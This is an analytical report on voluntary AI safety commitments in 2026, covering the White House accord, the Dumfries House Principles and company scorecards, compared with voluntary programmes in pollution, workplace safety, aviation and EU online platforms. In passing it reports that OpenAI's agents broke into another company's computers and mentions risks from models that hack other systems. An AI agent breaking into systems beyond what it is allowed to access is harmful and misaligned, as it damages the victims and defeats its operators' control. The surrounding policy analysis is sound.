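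Canada has had a voluntary code of conduct for advanced generative AI since 2023, covering accountability, safety, fairness, human oversight and robustness. Wang and colleagues mention the code but do not score any company against it, and no comparable public scorecard is known. When Canadian ministers met OpenAI in February 2026, they had little published evidence of whether companies had kept the promises in Canada's own code.

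### How the Summer 2026 index reached its grades

The institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. It used public documents and test results, plus a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven AI researchers and governance experts then graded each company from A to F in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each item should count. The institute averaged their grades.

Experts who graded the companies' safety work ranked Anthropic first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had scored higher than Anthropic in the White House study, but the results don't conflict because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had documented certain actions, whereas the experts judged how good its safety work was. Experts can recognise that a safeguard is weak even if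 it earns credit on a yes-or-no question.

Readers can't tell how far the experts disagreed, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. A C could mean that all seven thought a company was mediocre, or that some thought it was good and others terrible. Some of the items are also debatable, such as whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which is a position on policy rather than a safeguard.

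Few items in either scorecard concern the chatbots that people use every day. In the White House study, the main ones are the questions about children, privacy, and trust and safety teams. Each is worth one point in 30, so losing the point for protecting children would have lowered OpenAI's score only from 83% to 80%. Watermarking is worth four points.

The index is more useful here because it grades companies on an area called Current Harms. The area's nine items include user privacy, several published safety tests, and a new item on how companies respond to serious incidents, which comes closest to the questions raised by Tumbler Ridge. Anthropic got a B- in this area, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI an F. Meta got a D-, while the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C-, even though Meta's overall grade was higher than theirs. The overall ranking could therefore mislead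 a parent comparing chatbots. The Current Harms grade is also an imperfect guide for parents, because it covers military use of AI as well. Neither scorecard has a separate item for crisis messages or police referrals.

### The White House accord of September 2026

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September 2026. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 commitments, attended the September meeting but did not sign the new accord.

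Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of checks that each company promised:

- controls to monitor its models during training and use, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into other systems
- an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
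- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended"
- an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and receive the auditors' reports

This is more specific than the 2023 commitments because it identifies who should find problems and who should hear about them. But the company chooses the auditor, who reports to a committee of the company's board.

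The auditor also checks only whether controls operate as intended, and a bad control can pass that test. If OpenAI's staff correctly applied the old referral threshold to the Tumbler Ridge account, an auditor could have found that the system was working as intended, even though the threshold itself was the problem. An auditor might not examine such a case at all, because the risks named in the accord do not include suicide, harm to children or users who threaten violence.

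Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but none of the four layers gives one company a role in checking another. Duball reported that the White House announced no way of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding".

The government followed up in October, when Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

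On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

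Outsiders will soon be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, but they will have to wait longer to learn whether the auditor found anything. The pledges remain voluntary, and the listed deadlines don't include one for finishing the audits or publishing the findings. A company could meet every deadline before anyone had completed an audit. It could also hire its auditor a month before it had any minimum standards for the auditor to use.

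### The Dumfries House Principles

The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, came out of talks that began when King Charles invited technology leaders to his Scottish estate. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, helped run the talks. The ten principles are therefore not strictly promises to a government, though Britain's AI minister attended the first meeting.

Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should be responsible for the most consequential decisions. Developers should also make their systems "safe, honest and transparent by design", according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

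It is unclear whether any company signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories and adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that they have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement. Both accounts may be partly right if the companies agreed to the text without formally signing it. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says only that the organisers developed the principles with the companies. The foundation says the principles are not intended to prescribe a system of regulation.

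It would be unfair to judge the principles as a failed regulation, because a statement of values doesn't need an inspector the way a safety rule does. But they would be almost impossible to score. Wang and colleagues struggled to decide what counted as protecting children, and they would find it harder still to decide whether a chatbot respects human dignity. A company that changed nothing could say it had followed the principles, and critics would have little evidence to dispute the claim.

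### Did the new promises fix the old flaw?

Wang and colleagues saw a basic flaw in the 2023 commitments because companies made promises in public but nobody was assigned to monitor them or tell the public what had happened. When the White House announced the commitments, O'Brien and Miller reported that some called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

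| | 2023 commitments | 2026 White House accord | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Nobody assigned | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Nobody named |
| Who hears the results | The public, for one commitment out of eight | The board committee | No arrangement known |
| Deadlines | None for showing compliance | Dates for setting up the checks, but not for finishing an audit | None known |
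| After a breach | No penalty | No penalty announced | No enforcement |

The accord partly fixes the flaw, because each company is supposed to assign several people to check its controls. An auditor with good access could also find things that Wang and colleagues could not find in public documents. But the public may learn no more than before. The December deadlines only partly settled how the administration would monitor the companies. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses them.

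A breach might still have legal consequences, though under existing consumer protection law rather than the accord. That law can apply to companies that mislead the public about their products.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The accord came less than three months after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers, and it would have been hard to pass a law that fast. Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that changes in the technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI out of date and that agreement was hard to reach. Supporters saw a voluntary promise as the only kind they could realistically get in September.

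Common promises can also help companies settle on common methods. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and use the same ones in several countries. Labelling AI images is probably the best example, because most companies that make them follow a shared standard and score well. But labelling has a fairly clear technical solution, and there is no similar standard for deciding when a chatbot should stop answering a distressed user.

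In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a route to self-regulation. He calls it a positive step in many ways but notes that questions about governing the most advanced AI remain unanswered.

Other supporters hope that voluntary promises will lead to a law. In 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the promises alongside plans for an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The new accord also leaves room for legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give it legal force. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". If the companies share the results, lawmakers could learn from a year of audits which checks find faults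 and how much they cost.

Events after 2023 give this argument mixed support. The voluntary commitments stayed in place after President Biden's executive order on AI was rescinded. However, they were supposed to last only until regulation on the same issues took effect, and they ended up as a substitute for it.

### The case against

Critics think that promises without penalties leave the companies' incentives unchanged. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the accord that AI's harms could be reduced only through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Duball quotes him as saying that the American people bear the costs of the companies' unsafe decisions, and an auditor's report to the board would not change that.

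The retreat from earlier pledges supports this criticism. A promise to pause costs a company little until it has a dangerous and valuable model, when keeping the promise could cost a great deal. If competitors have made no such promise, the company has a strong reason to revise its own. Penalties that applied to every company would reduce that pressure, although a law in one country would not bind developers elsewhere.

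Vague promises can also do harm by making people think a problem is under control. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. A minister may feel less urgency to pass a law when there is a signed accord to point to. There is still no good evidence of how often this happens, and the Canadian government proposed legislation even after OpenAI had made its promises.

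The prospect of a law would give the accord more force, but Trump has opposed federal legislation, so companies may not have felt much pressure from the threat of one when they signed. This could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. LaCasse reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has already urged lawmakers to create a separate AI regulator and protect children.

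Vague promises are easier to fix than the lack of penalties for breaking them. Wang and colleagues recommend that each promise have a specific goal, suit the company making it and state what evidence would show that the company kept it. They also suggest a public progress report, for example six months after signing. OpenAI's promises to Canada would have been much easier to check if they had followed these recommendations.

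A promise to protect children could be rewritten in the same way. OpenAI could promise that, by a certain date, ChatGPT would offer a local helpline in at least 99% of test conversations about suicide held on teenagers' accounts. An outside tester would choose the conversations and publish the result. OpenAI could still miss the target without breaking a law, but the public could see that it had.

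## When did voluntary programmes work in other industries?

Governments have used voluntary programmes for decades to cut pollution, prevent injuries at work and remove hate speech from social media. Economists have evaluated many of these programmes, often with better data than outsiders have on chatbots. A few probably changed what companies did, though usually by less than the government announced.

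### Why a company cooperates when no law obliges it

A company may cooperate to avoid something worse. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled this as a bargain between a polluter and a regulator. Suppose that a law would cost the company *M*, and that the chance of the law passing if the company refuses to cooperate is *q*. Refusing then has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. If cooperating would prevent the law, the company should accept voluntary measures with a cost, *V*, that is no higher than this:

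*V* ≤ *q* × *M*

If a law would cost a company 100 (*M*) and has a 0.3 chance of passing (*q*), the company will spend up to 30. If an election cuts that chance to 0.1, the company will spend at most 10, even though the harm is as serious as before and the law would cost just as much.

The government also won't accept a deal that achieves less than it expects from waiting for the law. Suppose the law would deliver 100 units of protection at a cost of 1 each, but a company free to choose its own methods could deliver them for 0.8 each. Segerson and Miceli's *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), an earlier working paper, gives this flexibility as one of the main attractions of voluntary agreements. When *q* is 0.3, the government expects 30 units from waiting, and the company expects to spend 30, which would buy 37.5 units under its own methods. They can settle anywhere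 between 30 and 37.5 units, depending on who bargains better. When *q* is 0.1, the range falls to between 10 and 12.5. Both sides would be right to accept such a deal, but it would protect the public far less than the law would.

In the simple model, cooperating removes the threat altogether. If the company instead expects cooperation only to reduce the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.2, it saves an expected cost of 10 and should spend no more than that on cooperating. A minister who says a law is coming regardless therefore gives the company little reason to act early, except to prepare for the law. OpenAI's quick offer to Canada after ministers hinted at legislation fits the model, but bad publicity could also explain it.

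Companies may be willing to spend more to protect their reputations. Before the 33/50 programme, a US scheme to reduce toxic pollution, an advertisement named some of the country's biggest polluters. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the companies featured prominently in it immediately approached the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and promised to improve.

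Free expert help also gives companies a reason to cooperate. OpenAI would have wanted to know about the security flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent even if there had been no chance of a law. It has less to gain from a reviewer's advice to refer more users to the police, because following that advice would cost money and might drive away customers. Expert help may therefore be enough to get security flaws fixed, but the government may still need to threaten a law to change when companies refer users to the police.

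The threat of a law also works less well when it applies to a whole industry, because each company would like its competitors to do enough to prevent the law while it does nothing. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that, in its model, a group of companies would still have a reason to join an agreement. Companies can also lobby to reduce *q*, the chance of a law. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) therefore treats *q* as a result of the political contest instead of a fixed number.

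Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has blocked a stronger policy. In that case, the companies know that *q* is already low.

### The 33/50 programme and the selection effect

The EPA's 33/50 programme, started in 1991, asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that the agency invited 10,167 companies and that 1,294 joined. Members had to file a plan, and more than 82% set a specific target. The EPA offered technical help and public recognition, including certificates. The programme had no penalty for companies that refused to join or later dropped out.

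The programme looked very successful. The EPA said that companies had reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early. Between 1990 and 1996, members reduced their releases of the 17 chemicals by 59.3%.

But companies that did not join reduced theirs by 42.9% over the same period. If members would have made about the same reduction without the programme, it accounts for only the remaining 16.4 percentage points, or little more than a quarter of the members' reduction.

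Even that may be too generous, because the companies chose whether to join. A company that had already ordered cleaner equipment could sign up, install the equipment as planned and receive a certificate. Crediting the programme with that company's improvement would be an error known as the selection effect. The EPA's choice of baseline made this error more likely, since a company that joined in 1991 could count reductions it had made in 1989. An international treaty also already required countries to phase out two of the 17 chemicals because they damaged the ozone layer, although those two made up less than 15% of the releases in 1988.

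To reduce the selection effect, researchers can match each member with a non-member that looked similar before the programme started, then compare how much each one changed. Suppose two factories of the same size in the same industry each release 100 tonnes of pollution a year. The one that joins cuts its releases to 60 tonnes, and the other cuts to 70. The estimated effect of joining is a cut of 10 tonnes, rather than the full 40. This estimate could still be too high if the factory that joined had a manager who cared more about pollution and would have made deeper cuts anyway.

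Researchers who corrected for selection in the 33/50 programme reached different answers:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and found that joining had significantly reduced toxic releases.
- Vidovic and a different Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time that affected every company.
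- Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, then examined 2,034 factories belonging to 197 member companies. Factories that had made their own commitment did no better than those that had not.
- *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participating factories had reduced their releases significantly faster than others. The effect looked weaker when the researchers used data on which companies had joined instead of which factories had.

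The studies conflict partly because they made different comparisons. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its factories took part, so an improvement at that factory might not show up in company-wide records. The 2011 study compared only factories owned by member companies, so it would have missed the improvement if a company had joined and then reduced pollution at all its factories.

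Innes and Sam also found an effect, in a sample of 319 manufacturers, and a possible reason for it. Companies that had faced more inspections were more likely to join, and members were then inspected less, although the EPA had said publicly that joining would bring no relief from enforcement. If members did get such relief, the public got cleaner air in exchange for fewer inspections, a loss that the figures for toxic releases do not include. An AI company might similarly hope that helping a government institute would earn it gentler treatment from regulators who enforce consumer or privacy law.

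The 33/50 programme probably led some factories to cut pollution faster, but by much less than 59.3%. Researchers could test the EPA's claim of success only because a separate law made companies report their toxic releases whether or not they joined, which let them compare members with non-members.

### When researchers measured the threat itself

Most evaluations compare members with non-members, so they reveal little about the effect of a threat of regulation that both groups face. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the threat's in the American metal-finishing industry, which coats and polishes metal parts.

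In 1995 the EPA proposed limits on the industry's waste water. While that rule was pending, the agency and several trade groups launched the voluntary Strategic Goals Program, which ran from the end of 1997 to 2002. It had clear targets, such as halving the metals that factories released to air and water. Members could get free technical advice, compare their performance with other members', and have interns help with the paperwork.

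Brouhle and colleagues compared 65 member factories with 134 non-members. Over the whole period, joining produced little or no extra reduction in air pollution. Factories with more at stake in the proposed rule did reduce their pollution, whether or not they had joined. Factories likely to join made slower progress than others at first but faster progress later, around the time the EPA proposed a stricter version of the rule in 2001.

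The evidence that the threat of regulation reduced pollution is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured the threat partly by whether a factory had reduced the chemicals covered by the proposed rule as a share of its total releases. A factory that cuts those chemicals will usually cut its total pollution too, so some of the link between the threat and lower pollution is built into the measurement. But the free advice alone can't easily explain why members improved late, since it was available to them from the start.

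The EPA had threatened metal finishers with regulation, but in 2003 it exempted them from the final rule after finding that the rule would close half of the small firms that do this work for other companies. The threat only had to be believable while factories were making their decisions.

A later programme in Ohio suggests that being singled out can matter as much as joining. In 2007 the state's environmental agency invited 100 of its largest polluters to join the Tox-Minus Initiative. Forty-four of them agreed, along with nine other factories. Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton (2016), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs*, found that the invited factories significantly reduced their air pollution, whether or not they joined. Factories learned from the invitation that the state had noticed them. A government could get some of the same effect by telling a chatbot company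 that testers have found a fault in its product, even if the company then refuses a full review.

Participation in the Ohio programme also fell. All 53 members submitted information for the first progress report, but only 42 did for the second.

Griffiths and colleagues also summarise studies of other American programmes. Companies in Climate Wise, which aimed to reduce greenhouse gas emissions, improved for a year or two before the difference disappeared. Companies that reported to a voluntary register of greenhouse gases increased their emissions, while companies outside it reduced theirs. Some programmes did better. Green Lights, which promoted efficient lighting, saved energy, although some members would have changed their lights anyway. Factories in states with voluntary pollution prevention programmes released 10% to 15% less toxic pollution than factories in states without them.

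Green Lights asked companies to install efficient lighting, which could lower their electricity bills. A chatbot company similarly has its own reasons to fix a security hole, but it may have an incentive to avoid safeguards that make people use its product less.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 by creating Responsible Care, a set of ten principles and six codes that its members had to adopt. The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no mandatory targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the results.

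In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using reports from 3,606 factories between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They also compared each factory with others of its size and type.

Members did not improve faster than non-members. In some of the analysis they improved more slowly, but this result disappeared when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. It is safer to conclude that the programme did not measurably reduce toxic releases than that it made companies worse. Members may still have improved in areas that King and Lenox did not measure, such as preparing for emergencies.

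The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half, but companies outside Responsible Care were responsible for much of the improvement. If the association had used the industry-wide figure to advertise the programme, the claim would have been accurate but misleading.

Selection worked differently in Responsible Care than in Green Lights. Companies that polluted more than others of their kind were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. They had more to gain from looking responsible, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution*, point out that a programme can therefore look more effective than it is if it attracts companies already planning to improve, or less effective if it attracts those that find improvement hardest. They corrected for this, using data on 2,735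 factories from 1988 to 2001, and still found that membership had not reduced pollution. In some versions of their analysis, members did worse than comparable companies.

The association later added outside checks, which became compulsory in 2005. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that successful programmes often use third parties to check that members comply. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 factories from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on the chance or severity of accidents at 1,136 factories.

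One likely reason is that the certifiers checked whether a company had the right management system, so a factory could pass while releasing as much pollution as before. This is a discouraging precedent for the White House accord of September 2026, which also relies on outside auditors to check companies' controls.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants. A researcher they cite considered the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. It had the backing of the government's nuclear regulator, which the researcher called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice passed its findings to the regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. A plant manager who ignored the institute therefore risked government action as well as disapproval from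 colleagues. Nuclear operators were also few and competed less with one another, so the model may not transfer easily to AI companies competing to release better products.

### Workplace safety awards

A government programme can have strong admission rules and still fail to apply them later. In 1982 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) created the Voluntary Protection Programs to recognise workplaces with excellent safety systems. OSHA visits applicants before admitting them and requires injury rates below their industry's average. It exempts members from routine inspections but still inspects after deaths, serious injuries or complaints.

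OSHA admits workplaces to its voluntary programme because their injury rates are low. *Voluntary Protection Programs* explains that the agency uses the injury rates its members report to showcase the programme's success. Comparing those rates with the rest of the industry can't show that membership prevented any injuries, because members' rates were already low when they joined.

Membership more than doubled between 2003 and 2008, from 1,039 to 2,174 workplaces, partly because OSHA had made expansion a priority. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) found that the agency was not making sure that members still qualified. GAO looked at the 30 member workplaces where someone had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA was supposed to review each one's safety system and decide whether the workplace should stay in the programme, but the programme's files had no record of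 what staff had done. Some workplaces had broken safety rules in ways related to the deaths, including one with seven serious violations.

GAO also found that 12% of members had injury or illness rates above their industry's average, according to Insurance Journal (2009). One workplace had a rate four times the average, and another stayed in the programme after three deaths in five years. The rates members reported did not always match those OSHA found when it visited.

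OSHA could have removed these workplaces from its programme and put them back on the list for routine inspections. This penalty had real consequences for members, unlike anything in the 33/50 programme. But a company has little reason to worry about a penalty that staff rarely use, and an agency trying to expand its programme has a reason not to use it.

OSHA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations, but a later audit found similar problems. Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient* reported that 13% of members stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules. OSHA's policy allowed members with high injury rates to stay for up to six years. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs Require Better Information to Identify Participants* (2017) concluded that OSHA needed better information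 to identify member workplaces where contract workers had died. A workplace that gives its most dangerous jobs to contractors could look safe if its record leaves out their deaths.

None of this proves that the programme failed to prevent injuries. It had run for more than 25 years by the time GAO reported, but OSHA had never properly tested whether it did. After GAO recommended an evaluation in 2004, the agency hired consultants, but their study had a flawed design and too few responses to be reliable.

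### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation has a voluntary programme with a better reputation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed.

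In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for pilots to report near misses. It soon recognised that few pilots would want to confess their mistakes to an agency that could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's staff remove the names, look for patterns, and send warnings to the FAA and others who can fix the problem.

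Pilots also benefit from reporting, because the FAA will generally not penalise an unintentional violation that they report to NASA within ten days, even if it learns of the violation some other way. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports.

The programme is good at finding hazards, but it can't measure how common they are. A rise in reports about a confusing runway sign might mean that more pilots are misreading it or that more are willing to admit it. Researchers also can't say how many crashes the programme has prevented, because there is no group of similar pilots without access to it. The evidence for its value comes from the faults it has uncovered, which is reasonable evidence but not the same as a measured fall in accidents.

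Reporting is voluntary, but pilots value the offer of protection only because the FAA has the legal power to punish them. A government that copied the programme for chatbots could invite company employees to report cases in which staff nearly missed a dangerous user. Without a law, it could not protect those employees from being sued or dismissed, and it would have no penalties of its own to waive. It could still remove names from the reports and share the lessons with other companies. The employees who debated whether to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter might have used such a channel to warn that the referral threshold was too strict, without sending anyone the shooter's messages.

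### The EU's hate-speech code

Online platforms are a closer comparison because they also make decisions about huge numbers of private users. In May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code of conduct with the European Commission, the EU's executive body. They promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary.

The Commission then tested them repeatedly. In each round, organisations from across the EU reported posts that they believed were illegal, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes through special channels. They recorded how quickly each company responded and whether it removed the post. The Commission published these averages:

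| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |

The improvement up to 2019 is among the clearest in any voluntary programme. Companies failed the first test in public, knew another was coming, and did much better. Outsiders chose the posts and recorded the responses, so the results didn't depend on the companies' own figures.

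The threat of a law was also growing. When the first results came out, Věra Jourová, the EU's justice commissioner, warned the companies that they would have to act quickly to convince her that an approach without legislation could work. In June 2017 Germany's parliament passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to deal with illegal posts. The companies may have hired more reviewers because of the code, the German law or both. No one can compare them with similar companies outside the code, because the largest platforms joined it together. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same difficulty with voluntary programmes in other concentrated industries.

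The later decline shows why a government needs to keep testing. If the Commission had stopped in 2020, its last result would have been that the companies reviewed 90% of reports within a day. Two years later the figure was 64%. The companies were still keeping their promise, which required them to review only a majority of reports within a day. The testers did not always report the same mix of posts, which may explain some of the fall, but probably not all of it.

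The removal rate is also an imperfect measure of success. It leaves out hate speech that nobody reported, and a company could score 100% by removing every reported post, including legal ones. Because the testers might sometimes be wrong about the law, the Commission did not ask for a 100% removal rate. A review that praised a chatbot company for referring more users to the police would similarly encourage it to refer too many, and a mistaken police report would harm a user more than the removal of a legal post.

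### The EU's disinformation code

The EU's code on disinformation had a weaker start. Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the first version in 2018, agreeing, for example, to act against fake accounts and make political advertising more transparent. The companies reported on their own work. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that the reports lacked common measures, so outsiders could not properly compare companies or tell whether the code was working.

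A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments and regular reports that included figures for individual countries. By then the EU was about to adopt the Digital Services Act, a law that makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Fines for breaking it can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. The Commission criticised the company's first report under the new code for its lack of data. In May 2023 Twitter withdrew from the code, which allowed it to leave without penalty. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's legal obligations would remain. The main duties of the Digital Services Act began to apply to the company three months later.

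Twitter's departure from the EU's code on disinformation shows that a company may leave a voluntary programme when its owners or priorities change. The other signatories stayed, but the public lost the reports that Twitter would have published about its own work. The Commission could still demand information from Twitter under the Digital Services Act, but without that law it could have done little more than criticise the company.

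The EU later tied both codes to the law. The hate-speech code became part of the Digital Services Act's framework in January 2025, and the disinformation code followed in July. Signing is still voluntary, but the independent auditors who examine platforms each year under the Act must also check whether those that signed have kept their commitments. Regulators can take a company's participation into account when they judge whether it has done enough to reduce risks.

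This gave companies a stronger reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to make fewer. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add the fact-checks envisaged by the disinformation code to its search results or YouTube videos, and that it would withdraw from its fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the law. A government that wants to turn chatbot companies' promises into legal duties should expect some companies to reconsider those promises.

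### Which conditions hold for chatbots?

Four conditions recur in these programmes, although none guaranteed success. A measurable target made it possible to tell whether a company had improved, and independent data meant the company was not the only judge. A credible threat gave the company a reason to make changes it would not have made for its own benefit. Consequences for leaving the programme made companies keep their promises after the publicity faded.

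| Programme | Measurable target | Data from outside the programme | Credible threat | Cost of leaving | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | Yes | Yes, from compulsory reports | Some, from other pollution rules | None | Mixed, and smaller than the EPA's figures |
| Strategic Goals Program | Yes | Yes, from compulsory reports | Yes | None | Little overall, with later gains |
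| Responsible Care | No | Yes, from compulsory reports | Weak | Loss of membership, but no expulsions | None on pollution |
| Workplace safety awards | Yes | Partly, from occasional visits | Yes, but rarely used | Return of routine inspections | Never properly tested |
| Pilots' reports | No | Yes, reports go to NASA | Yes, from FAA penalties | Loss of protection from penalties | Hazards found, but crashes prevented unknown |
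| EU hate-speech code | Yes | Yes, from outside testers | Yes, and growing | None before 2025 | Large early gains, then a decline |
| EU disinformation code | Few at first | Little at first | Weak at first, stronger from 2022 | None before 2025 | Unclear |

A voluntary programme for chatbots could meet the first condition for some safeguards. For example, a government and a company could agree on how quickly staff should review a conversation that appears to threaten someone's life. So far, most companies have promised to improve without saying by how much. AI companies' promises to the White House were also vague, so the researchers who scored them had to write their own questions.

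Independent data exist only for what a user can see. The hate-speech tests are a good model for collecting such data. Outside groups could send each chatbot a new set of conversations every six months, record the answers and publish each company's results. But no law requires every chatbot company to report missed warnings or mistaken bans, the way American factories must report toxic releases. Researchers therefore have no figures on these errors with which to compare companies that accepted a review and companies that refused.

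The credibility of the threat depends on the country and can change within months. Canada has a bill before Parliament, while Britain's government has sent mixed signals about compulsory testing. In the United States, the Democrats' victory in the November elections has probably raised *q*, but a new law would still need President Trump's signature. A company that sells the same chatbot in all three countries may respond to the strongest threat, so a serious law in one country could improve the product elsewhere. But the company could also limit its changes to that country, especially if the changes involve local police or helplines.

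A company that leaves a voluntary review of its chatbot faces almost no consequences. Twitter had to leave the disinformation code publicly, but a company could stop cooperating with Britain's institute without its customers finding out. Without passing a law, a government could put modest pressure on companies to take part by announcing when one refuses or ends a review. It could also refuse to buy that company's products, though this would work better against a company that wants government contracts than against one that sells mainly to consumers.

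Chatbots have one advantage over the chemical industry because a handful of companies make the most popular products. A government can name each one, so a company such as OpenAI would find it much harder to escape notice. The 33/50 programme had 1,294 companies, which were so little known that a researcher needed some effort even to obtain the list.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The EPA could measure a factory's progress because a pound of a given chemical is the same wherever it is released, but bad conversations have no equivalent unit. The same answer about medication could reassure one user and help another to overdose, and the company may never learn which user it was answering. King and Lenox could use official toxicity levels to compare arsenic with rubbing alcohol, but nobody has agreed on how many mistaken police visits would outweigh one missed threat.

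Reducing toxic pollution is beneficial, at least until it becomes too expensive, but both too few and too many police referrals can harm people. If a review set a target of doubling referrals, a company could meet it by lowering its threshold, which would send officers to the homes of people who were joking or writing fiction. A sensible target would have to cover both kinds of error, so someone would have to read samples of both the cases the company referred and those it did not.

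Another difference is that a chatbot company can change its model or filters several times between annual reports. A factory's equipment may stay the same for years, so annual figures give a fair picture of it. Programmes such as Climate Wise lost their effect within a year or two, and a chatbot safeguard could weaken much sooner.

Researchers who studied pollution could compare hundreds or thousands of factories, but there are only four or five leading chatbots. Having so few companies makes them easier to name, but also makes it harder to tell whether a review worked. A company that joined a review and then improved might have done so because it hired a better safety team that year.

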